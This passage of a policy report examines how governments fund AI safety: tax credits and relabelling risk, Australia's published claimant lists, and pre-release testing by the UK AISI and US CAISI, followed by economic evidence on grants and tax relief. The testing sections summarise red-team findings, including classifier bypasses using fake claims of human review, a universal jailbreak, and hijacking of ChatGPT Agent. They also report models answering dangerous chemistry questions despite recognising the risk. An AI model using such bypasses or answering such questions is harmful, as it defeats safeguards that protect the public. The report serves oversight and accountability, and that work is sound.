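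The larger claim could be honest, because a model that produces the right formula is doing what its user intends, and the work therefore fits the usual definition of alignment. ARI's list makes the claim even easier to justify, since it includes both alignment and "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which could describe much of ordinary product design. A stricter rule might pay only for research on the method itself, such as how people can judge answers too long or technical for them to check, and exclude routine training for a product. That would remove most of the $20 million, but an official would still have to decide which work was research and which was routine training.

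Interpretability research is easier to find in a company's accounts, because a separate team often does the work with its own tools. But nobody knows in advance how useful it will be, or for what. Researchers studying why a model deceives people may discover a pattern in its internal numbers that helps detect deception. The same tools may show their colleagues why the model makes arithmetic mistakes, and the company can then sell a more capable model. The company may not yet know which of these will happen when it files its tax return.

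Interpretability is probably a better candidate for a tax credit than training on human feedback. Its boundaries are clearer, and other researchers can use the methods once they are public. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train their chatbots on human feedback even without a credit.

Even with workable definitions, a tax credit would probably go mostly to research that companies already favour, because it lowers the cost of all qualifying research by the same proportion and lets companies choose what to study. Neglected subjects, such as the safety of many interacting AI systems, would gain little, because a company would still pay 75% of the cost of research it sees no commercial benefit in. Congress could offer a higher rate for a short list of such subjects, but someone would then have to keep the list up to date.

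Arbel says the most serious objection to a research subsidy is that safety is hard to separate from capability. He acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. He says he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation and audit systems to deal with this. He also argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, and that it would be "economically irrational" for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially when doing so could damage their reputations.

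That is a good answer to the fear that companies will use the credit to fund secret capability research, but a weak one to relabelling, which doesn't require an elaborate scheme. A company can carry on with its plans while its accountants describe some of the spending as safety research. For a possible $35 million, it is rational to hire a few accountants to look for qualifying work, and much of what they find may qualify under a reasonable reading of the law. The risk to the company's reputation is also small if the public can't see who has claimed the credit.

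According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel also argue that the government should begin with broad categories of spending that it can verify and refine them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect measures of safety would only favour capability research. The comparison with orphan drugs is less helpful here, as they partly concede. A drug company claims the credit for clinical tests that a regulator requires, and the regulator eventually decides whether the drug works, but no agency has that role for alignment research. Broad categories would also be hard to narrow later, because the companies that benefited would lobby to keep them.

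ARI relies more on publication. Haykel argues that if claimants have to publish their findings, outsiders can judge whether the credit is producing meaningful research. This would help, and existing research relief doesn't require it. A paper can show that the work was about safety and how good it was, but not how much it cost or whether the company would have done it without the credit. Developers also publish many safety papers already, so a company could satisfy much of the requirement with work it had planned to release.

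Tax officials would have to resolve the remaining arguments. The IRS has decades of experience with research claims but no record of giving clear answers. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther 2022) lists disputes over IRS administration among the existing credit's main problems, and devotes an appendix to the debate over what counts as qualified research. A safety credit would add a second test, of the research's purpose. NIST could supply the technical knowledge, and requiring its experts to approve large projects in advance would probably prevent more relabelling than audits years later. Advance approval would also make the credit slower and more like a grant, and so less appealing to companies.

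### Permanent relief and confidential claims

Congress created the research credit in 1981 as a temporary measure, due to expire after 1985. It extended the credit repeatedly for more than 30 years, and each extension was a chance to ask whether the credit worked. In 2015 Congress made the credit permanent, so it can now cost tens of billions of dollars a year without another vote. ARI's credit would at least come up for renewal after ten years, but that is a very long time in AI research. ChatGPT was little more than two years old when ARI made its proposal.

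The law requires the government to publish a list of tax expenditures with the budget each year. The Treasury's list has one entry for the research credit and another for the immediate deduction of research costs. The Treasury estimates both as if companies would behave the same way without the relief, so the figures don't show how much a repeal would raise. The estimates also depend on which of the Treasury's two definitions of normal taxation is used. Under one of them, the immediate deduction is not a tax expenditure and has a cost of zero.

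Figures on who benefits are sparse and old. In its 2026 report, the Congressional Research Service had to use IRS data from 2014, when companies claimed $12.6 billion in research credits. Manufacturers accounted for 59% of this and the information sector for 17%. In 2013, the most recent year with figures by company size, companies with receipts of $250 million or more made 14% of the claims but accounted for 85% of the total value. The data can't show how much went to AI, let alone to AI safety.

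The names of claimants are secret because federal law makes tax returns confidential. There is good reason for this, since returns reveal a company's income, costs and plans. The committees of Congress that write tax law can obtain individual returns, but they must examine anything that identifies a taxpayer in closed session. Other members of Congress and the public have no such right. A listed company may mention its research credits in its annual accounts, but usually as one figure for all its research.

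If Congress had passed ARI's credit, a developer could have received $35 million in a year without any public record of the payment. The UK government published a notice even for its small contract with SaferAI, and NSF names the recipients of its grants. The papers and risk policies that ARI would require wouldn't reveal who claimed the credit, because companies that don't claim it publish them too.

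Secrecy also makes relabelling harder to detect. Former employees, rival companies and academics may know that a project described as safety research was product development, but they can't object to a claim they don't know about. The IRS may audit the company, but it can't tell the public what it found.

### Australia's list of claimants

Australia has relaxed this secrecy for research tax relief. Since July 2021, the law has required the Australian Taxation Office to publish the name and business number of every company that claims the research and development tax incentive, along with the amount of research spending it reported. Companies can't opt out. The office's *R&D tax incentive transparency reports* explains that the details are published two years after the end of the financial year in question, to reduce the risk of revealing commercially sensitive plans.

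The first list appeared in October 2024 and covered 2021–22. It named 11,545 companies with a total of A$11.2 billion in claims, David Adams reported for the business news site SmartCompany. The software company Atlassian came first, with A$200 million of research spending. The second list, for 2022–23, came out on 25 September 2025, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Focus of the R&DTI report* (2025). Startup Daily's *Atlassian made Australia's biggest claim for the R&D tax incentive* reported that the total had risen to A$16.2 billion and that Atlassian was first again, with more than A$220 million. The tax office's *R&D transparency report 2023–24 publishing in September* (2026) announced a third list for September 2026.

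These totals are the amounts companies spent on research. The lists omit the tax benefit each company received, though the incentive as a whole costs taxpayers roughly A$4.6 billion a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Only scant relief in Australia's R&D tax break plans, groups say*. The lists also don't describe the research, so a reader can learn that Atlassian does a lot of it but not whether any concerns AI safety. When a group of companies files a single tax return, only the head company is listed.

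The lists also don't show whether a claim was valid. If the tax office reduces a company's claim, the law still requires it to publish the company's own figure, which changes only if the company corrects it. Companies must register with the industry department before they can claim, but registration confirms only that the application is complete, not that the work is eligible. A company that relabelled ordinary product development as research could therefore stay on the list at the full amount even after the tax office caught it.

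Australian officials hope that publishing details of participating companies will encourage them to claim honestly. Innes Willox, who leads the employers' association Ai Group, supports openness about public money but called this effect "questionable", in remarks published by Food & Drink Business. He argued that the tax office should pursue companies it suspects rather than publish details of every participant, and that the list might even serve as a "shopping list" for dishonest operators. The tax office hasn't shown that the lists have reduced false claims, and outsiders are unlikely to spot false claims from so little information about each company.

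Draft legislation in Australia would also raise the rates of tax relief but narrow what counts as research, excluding supporting activities such as pilot studies and literature reviews. Medical researchers object that this preparatory work is often essential to clinical trials. An AI safety credit would lead to similar arguments, for example over whether it should cover the cost of building the software researchers use to run their tests.

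A safety credit could easily be more open than the Australian scheme. Claiming it would be voluntary, so Congress could require companies to consent to publication in order to receive it. Each published entry should give the company's name, the value of the credit, the increase in spending, and a sentence or two on each large project, with links to any papers. It should also show whether the tax authority rejected part of the claim. Companies might reasonably ask for a delay, but two years would be too long in a field that changes so quickly. Publishing six months after the claim would protect most commercial plans and still give critics time to object before the next claim.

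### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? No. The existing US research credit is permanent, and its cost depends on how much companies claim. ARI's proposal would require a new vote after ten years.
2. Does the funder name the recipients? Not in the US, where tax returns are confidential. Australia names every claimant, after two years.
3. Does it publish the terms? Yes. The rates and conditions are in the tax code, where anyone can read them. How officials apply them to a particular company is usually secret.
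4. Does anyone publish the results? Existing relief doesn't require it. ARI would make companies publish their findings, with exceptions for security, but not what the research cost.
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? Congress would have to repeal a credit by a public vote. The rejection of a single company's claim stays confidential unless the company takes the dispute to court, and even Australia's lists leave it out.

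## Government institutes that test AI models themselves

The British and American governments also employ their own researchers to test AI models, at AISI and US CAISI. A government with its own institute sees the results first and doesn't have to wait for a company's tax return.

The best time to find a dangerous flaw in a model is before its release, while the developer can still change it. But developers guard unreleased models closely, because rivals could copy their ideas and thieves could sell the models. Government testers have no competing product and can hold security clearances, so developers have less to fear from them.

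Some tests also depend on classified government information. A tester may need it, for example, to judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent would work. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer to the House of Lords in March 2026 that AISI works particularly closely with Britain's security partners on such matters.

Ministers can also call on their own experts at short notice. In 2026 AISI tested two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. The government then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of a Lords debate that June. A contractor hired to run a fixed set of tests could not easily have switched to that work.

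The main difficulty is recruitment. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Congress in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector.

### Budgets, staff and legal basis

DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million for 2025/26. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget. DSIT said the figures were a guide and that its actual spending might differ.

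In October 2026 the government promised an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the money, so it could double AISI's budget for two years or raise it by a smaller amount for longer.

US CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is slightly less than the first round of NSF's safety grants. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI's £60 million is roughly $80 million, more than five times CAISI's total.

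| | AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | £60 million planned for 2026/27, before any of the extra £120 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million of the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff |
| Place in government | Cabinet Office, after the abolition of DSIT | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Law establishing it | None | None, though members of Congress have proposed one |
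| Power to demand a model for testing | None | None |

No law establishes either institute, so both depend on the government in power. The American one has been renamed twice. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

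Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has proposed a bill to make US CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. In the Senate, members of both parties introduced a separate bill in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In November US CAISI was still receiving $10 million a year.

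### How a pre-release test works

A developer first agrees to let the institute test a model. They have to settle which versions the testers will receive, when, and how confidential information will be handled. Government researchers testing Anthropic's models have had unusually deep access. In September 2025 the company said it had given them systems at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

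Access to several versions of a model lets testers measure what it can do separately from how well its safeguards work. To find out whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, for example, they can question a version without safeguards. If its advice is good, the safeguards become very important, and the testers can spend their remaining time trying to get past them. Many developers' safeguards include a classifier, a separate program that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for almost any forbidden question.

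The testers then report to the developer, which decides whether to fix the flaw, delay the model or release it anyway. Some findings may later appear in the model's system card, a document describing the developer's tests and safeguards.

Short testing periods limit what the testers can do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks American developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. A month may be enough to find jailbreaks, but it leaves little time to run a large study with human volunteers or redesign a safeguard.

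### What developers changed

The best-documented changes date from 2025. Anthropic reported that testers from the two institutes had got past early versions of its classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the conversation. The company fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards, which should protect against a wider range of attacks than a fix for one jailbreak.

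OpenAI described a more conventional security problem in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. US CAISI found two flaws that an attacker could combine with a method for hijacking the agent to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also credited AISI with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of these reports led to software fixes or further training of OpenAI's classifiers.

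These accounts come from the developers, which choose what to disclose and benefit from appearing cooperative. The accounts are still probably accurate, because they are specific and somewhat embarrassing to the companies. They don't show whether the companies would have found the same flaws themselves. Companies also employ testers and hire outside firms, so some of the improvements might have happened without public money.

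The 2026 tests of Mythos and Fable had a less clear result. In June, a peer told the Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before release, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister confirmed the tests but did not respond directly to the claim about the release. Transformer found that Anthropic's system card for the two models and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by US CAISI. The developer may have fixed a listed vulnerability, partly fixed it or decided to tolerate it.

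The US government soon forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to both models. US CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before the models went offline. According to Transformer, presidential advisers and cabinet members influenced the decision much more than those tests did.

### Access that others can withdraw

Developers' cooperation has been incomplete from the start. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit in November 2023. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

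When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. The company said the model was available only to a group of American organisations. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

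The American government had a plausible security reason for the request, because a model that can find weaknesses in software is dangerous to share before the software's owner has had a chance to fix them. But the request also made AISI, a British institute, dependent on the speed of American testing. If US CAISI has to do that testing, it could delay AISI's work, because its budget is much smaller.

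By 12 October, AISI had resumed testing American models before release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government did not say what terms, if any, it had accepted in return.

In the June debate, the peer who raised Fable's release asked the government to give AISI a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister replied that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks. The European Commission already has powers over models under the AI Act. A similar British law would help if a developer refused access for its own convenience. It would be less useful if the US government objected, because an American company might then have to keep its model out of Britain.

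### What Parliament can find out

In February 2026 an MP asked what information the government held about AISI's assessment of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 5 March that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*). He had given the same reply in January, when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release.

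The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows why the refusal matters. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. AISI may have missed the problem, warned xAI and been ignored, never tested that version, or considered such images outside its remit. MPs would need to know which happened to decide whether AISI needs better tests, more power or a wider remit.

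The government doesn't apply its policy consistently. Ministers named Mythos and Fable in June and Gemini 4 Argon in October, when the access reflected well on AISI. But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also admitted the loss of Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee. In the same letter, he pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

Even the number of models tested is vague. Narayan told MPs in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), also gave the figure as "more than 30" in July 2026. Readers can't tell whether AISI tested only a few models in between or officials reused an old number.

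Committees can question AISI's leaders directly, but they have had trouble arranging this. In July 2026, the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. He wrote that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

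### What Congress can find out

US CAISI used to publish some of its results, including a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI remove an announcement of its testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

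The public may still learn about US CAISI's work from its partners. In October the company Scale AI announced DualChem, a test it had developed with the institute, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. About 30 leading models answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average. Many models recognised that a question might be dangerous but answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This information is useful, but Congress can't rely on companies to report what a public institute finds.

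The rules for future tests are also secret. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

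Five Democratic senators suggested a compromise in August when they asked the administration for an unclassified letter explaining its policy on restricting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Congress could also make a report in this format a condition of US CAISI's yearly funding.

### Does confidentiality pay for itself?

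One argument for confidentiality is that the institutes cannot legally force developers to accept tests, and a developer has more reason to agree if its model's flaws will not immediately become news. If AISI published everything, it might receive fewer models, or receive them too late to influence their design. Publishing details of a jailbreak could also help attackers.

Parliament can't judge whether £60 million a year is good value without knowing at least how many models AISI tested before release, how many serious flaws it found and how many of those the developers fixed. These totals would be little use to an attacker. The commercial argument for secrecy is also weaker once a model is on sale, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of AISI's findings.

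GAO, Congress's auditor, has shown that a public body can report test results while keeping its methods secret. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to see whether they would help plan an attack. The investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld the prompts from its published report and did not identify the chatbots in the detailed findings, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

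GAO needed no agreement from developers because it tested products already on the market, so its tests don't prove that developers would accept the same publicity for unreleased models. GAO also ran too few trials to compare the products reliably. AISI could reduce the risk of losing access by publishing yearly totals only after the models are released, and by giving the details to a small committee in private. Naming developers that refused access would be more contentious, but it would give companies a reason to cooperate that they currently lack.

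### Changes in late 2026

Britain has made AISI more prominent but has not given it more power. In October ministers said they would consider changing a cybersecurity bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

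In early December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Advice to a prime minister usually stays private, so its publication was welcome, though Burnham chose which letter the public would see.

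US CAISI has become less independent. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and influence. The centre has no permanent director to resist such pressure. The White House removed one in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months.

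### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? Congress funds US CAISI through yearly appropriations. Parliament approves AISI's money only as part of a larger departmental budget, though the government has published a planned figure for each year to 2029/30.
2. Does the funder name the recipients? The institutes are the recipients, and both are public bodies. The names of the developers whose models they test are public only in some cases.
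3. Does it publish the terms? Mostly not. Developers have described some of the access they gave, but the White House has kept its testing framework secret and removed the announcement of three agreements.
4. Does anyone publish the results? In part. AISI publishes some findings and developers mention others in their system cards. US CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? Seldom. Britain doesn't routinely name developers that refuse access. The loss of Mythos 5.1 became public through press reports and a letter to a parliamentary committee.

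## Measured effects of grants, contracts, tax credits and prizes on research

Economists have measured the effects of public funding on energy start-ups, medical research, defence suppliers and Chinese manufacturers. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI safety, so most of the evidence on which kind of funding works comes from other fields. That evidence needs to be applied with care because a few companies hold the most capable AI models, and researchers have no agreed measure of how much safer a discovery makes them. Patents, the usual measure of results in these studies, also matter little in alignment research.

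Comparing everyone who won money with everyone who lost is misleading, because a funder that chooses well picks researchers who would have done better anyway. A common solution is a regression discontinuity design. Suppose officials rank 11 applicants and have money for two. The second-place applicant wins and the third-place applicant gets nothing, although the two are probably about equally good. If narrow winners do consistently better than narrow losers across hundreds of competitions, the money is probably the reason. The method works only if nobody can adjust the ranking to push a favourite over the line. It also measures the effect on borderline applicants, who may respond differently from outstanding ones.

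### Grants to small firms

The US Department of Energy ranks the small firms that apply for its research grants. A separate office decides how many firms in each competition will get money, so the officials who rank them don't know the cutoff in advance. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used records of more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

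A first grant, worth up to $150,000, raised a firm's later patents by about 250%, with more weight given to patents that later patents cited. The average on this measure was 12, so the gain was about 30. The grant also raised the firm's employment by about 19% and its revenue by 15%.

Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million. The second grant doubled firms' average patent score from 20 to about 40, but it provided more than six times as much money as the first. Per dollar, the first grant raised the score roughly ten times as much. Howell's estimate for the second grant is less reliable, because too few firms competed for her to compare narrow winners with narrow losers. She compared all the winners with all the losers, which would tend to overstate the second grant's effect.

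In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research, Howell reports that almost 40% of first-stage grant winners did not apply for the second grant, and that these were disproportionately firms that had already attracted venture capital. Each previous award a firm had won reduced the first-stage grant's effect on its patents by about 20%.

A grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, in an early version of Howell's study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell concluded that investors being impressed by the official endorsement probably doesn't explain the results. Research on EU grants by Santoleri et al. supports this conclusion, since firms that received only a "quality stamp" and no money did not improve.

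These results probably apply to a young safety company with a promising method and few investors. They suggest that a government should make many small first grants before making large ones to organisations it already knows. But $150,000 may buy much less useful work in AI safety, where the computing time for an experiment on a large model can cost that much.

The results have little bearing on frontier developers, which can raise billions of dollars without government help. They also don't apply well to non-profit safety groups, because philanthropists may fund a project that a government turns down. The energy firms that lost had fewer alternatives, since only about one in ten later raised venture capital.

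Howell could not link a firm's patents to the particular project the government paid for, and the same difficulty would arise in AI safety. A comparison of the Alignment Project's 60 winners with its 41 losing finalists would also be too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Grants to universities

University research affects companies less directly, through papers that company staff read. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research.

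Azoulay and colleagues tested whether extra public money in a research field led to more company patents there, using windfalls that arise from how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. About 180 NIH committees, each responsible for a scientific topic, score the applications. Separate institutes, mostly responsible for particular diseases, then fund applications in order of score until their money runs out. Suppose ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the cancer institute's cut-off, and on average five would win. If seven win, the field gets a windfall that has little to do with its scientific promise.

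Azoulay and colleagues studied patents from 1980 to 2012 and found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one for every two or three grants. They also counted related company patents that did not cite any NIH research, so their figure allows for the possibility that public research displaced some private work.

Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. The grants' influence on patents was also mostly indirect. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, reported on an analysis of 365,380 NIH grants, which found that 8.4% led directly to a patent, while about 31% produced research that a company's patent later cited.

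Governments that fund alignment research at universities hope for a similar effect, and the medical evidence makes that hope reasonable. A grant for research on the statistics of rare failures could help a developer in a way that neither the researcher nor the funder expected. An evaluation that measured only the intended result would miss this benefit.

The influence of publicly funded AI safety research would be much harder to trace than that of NIH research. Drug companies patent their discoveries and cite the science behind them, but an AI developer can use a paper to change how it trains a model without disclosing it. Researchers could count how often developers' papers and system cards cite publicly funded work, but no study seems to have done this systematically, and the count would miss any method a company adopted without saying so. Drug companies also had decades to use the NIH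 research, while safety research may have only a year or two to influence a model before a very different one replaces it.

Patents can be a badly misleading measure of research. In another study, Howell and four colleagues found that researchers at 22 American universities published less when federal funding in their fields fell, especially basic and highly cited work. Their chance of founding a high-technology start-up almost halved, but their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled.

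According to NBER, the researchers had partly replaced federal grants with money from companies, which wanted rights to the results. This is a concern for AI safety because an alignment researcher who lost a government grant and took a developer's money instead might do just as much research but publish less of it. The total amount of safety research would seem unaffected, but regulators and rival developers would learn less from it.

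### Contracts with narrow and open topics

A government that buys research has to decide how precisely to specify it. The US Air Force buys small research projects through competitions, traditionally on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Reviewers scored proposals in both kinds of competition the same way.

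In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) compared narrow winners with narrow losers in each kind of competition. Their main sample had about 7,300 proposals from 3,200 firms between 2017 and 2019. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later getting an ordinary defence contract by 9.8 percentage points, about half the average rate. It raised the chance of getting venture capital by six points, about two-thirds of the average, and led to more patents.

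Winning a competition on a narrow topic had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, even for awards going back to 2003, but it made a firm more likely to win another award from the same small-business programme. The final version, *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), came to the same conclusions.

Howell and colleagues found that open awards had larger effects even among firms that applied to both kinds of competition. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because open competitions attracted younger and smaller firms, which might have benefited more from any award. Within the traditional programme, awards also had larger effects on innovation when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues estimated that an open competition was worth about $700,000 more to the Air Force than a narrow one, after costs. The Air Force later gave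 open competitions 80% of the budget for a time.

This is good evidence for letting researchers suggest the work when a government doesn't know what is possible, as is often true in AI safety. DARPA's SABER programme, which lets bidders propose ways to attack military AI, fits the finding better than AISI's order to Deloitte for chemistry and biology questions with marking schemes.

Howell and colleagues' findings don't show that AISI should stop ordering specific tests, because they judged whether the military had adopted a technology by whether the firm won a later contract. That measure makes sense for aircraft paint, because an Air Force that likes the prototype will buy more. But a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may be complete on delivery. AISI could use it on 20 models without paying the supplier again, and a study of later contracts would record no effect.

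The finding about repeat winners is more troubling because governments in Europe and America already buy many of their AI tests from a small group of suppliers. If a first contract mostly helps a company win the next one, its past contracts are weak evidence that its tests are good. A buyer could check the tests by asking a second supplier to test the same model for the same danger and comparing the results.

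### Tax relief for research

In 2008 the UK extended its more generous research tax relief to larger companies, and doubled the limit on a qualifying company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies under the new limit could deduct an extra 75% of their research spending from taxable profits, compared with 30% for those that stayed above it. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, compared companies on either side of the €86 million limit. They used each company's 2007 assets because few companies would have adjusted their size that early to qualify.

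Companies below the cutoff more than doubled their research spending, and their patents rose by about 60%. The rise in patents is evidence that they weren't just relabelling office costs as research, since that wouldn't produce inventions. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated that between 2006 and 2011 the British tax relief as a whole led to about $2 of private research for every $1 it cost taxpayers.

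These effects are large, but a frontier developer would probably not respond in the same way. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), attributes them to companies that were short of money. The effect of tax support also varied widely with company size in research described on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy. One euro of support led to more than €1.40 of research in companies with fewer than 50 employees, €1 in medium-sized ones, and only about 40 cents in those with 250 or more.

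At 40 cents of extra research per euro of credit, a government gives up €2.50 in tax for each extra euro of research. The $35 million safety credit in the earlier example would lead the developer to do about $14 million of additional work. The 40-cent estimate is for research in general, so it could be too high or too low for safety research. A credit might have more effect if managers otherwise see safety work as a pure cost, or less if they care mainly about releasing the next model first.

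Evidence from tax credits for investing in start-ups suggests that the second possibility is realistic. More than 14 countries and most American states offer these credits. Howell and her colleagues found that the American credits increased the number of these investments by about 18% without creating more high-technology firms or jobs. Some of the investments would have happened anyway, and people had labelled ordinary stakes in family businesses as start-up investments to claim the credit. Professional investors hardly responded. One explained, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." A developer that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from its next model may view a safety credit in much the same way.

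### How much research is relabelled

The most detailed measurement of relabelling comes from China. Since 2008, qualifying high-technology companies there have paid a 15% profit tax instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, large companies must spend at least 3% of their sales on research, medium-sized companies 4%, and small companies 6%.

A hypothetical company has sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million. It spends 22 million yuan on research and must reach 30 million to save 10 million yuan in tax. It could do another 8 million yuan of research, or its accountants could reclassify 8 million yuan of office salaries and travel costs as research.

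*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) looked for the second response in the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold for their size. Their other administrative costs fell sharply at the same threshold. In large companies the fall was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. The thresholds for other sizes of company had no such effect.

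Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2% of the reported research was relabelled. Some of the fall in administrative costs might have come from companies really moving staff from administration into research, or starting to record research they had previously overlooked. But the sudden fall at each threshold makes it hard to believe that such changes explain most of it.

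The Chinese figure can't be used to predict how much relabelling a tax credit for AI safety would cause. Such a credit could lead to more relabelling than the Chinese scheme, and auditors would have more trouble proving it, because calling human feedback training "alignment" may be defensible, whereas recording a travel bill as research is plainly wrong.

Chen and colleagues also found that a credit with a threshold can be better than an ordinary one when relabelling is common. A high threshold reduces the number of claims, so auditors can examine each one more closely than if every company could claim. Auditing would be easier for an AI safety credit, because there are so few frontier developers that a tax authority could examine every claim. The threshold still has to be demanding, unlike ARI's growth condition, which one extra dollar would satisfy.

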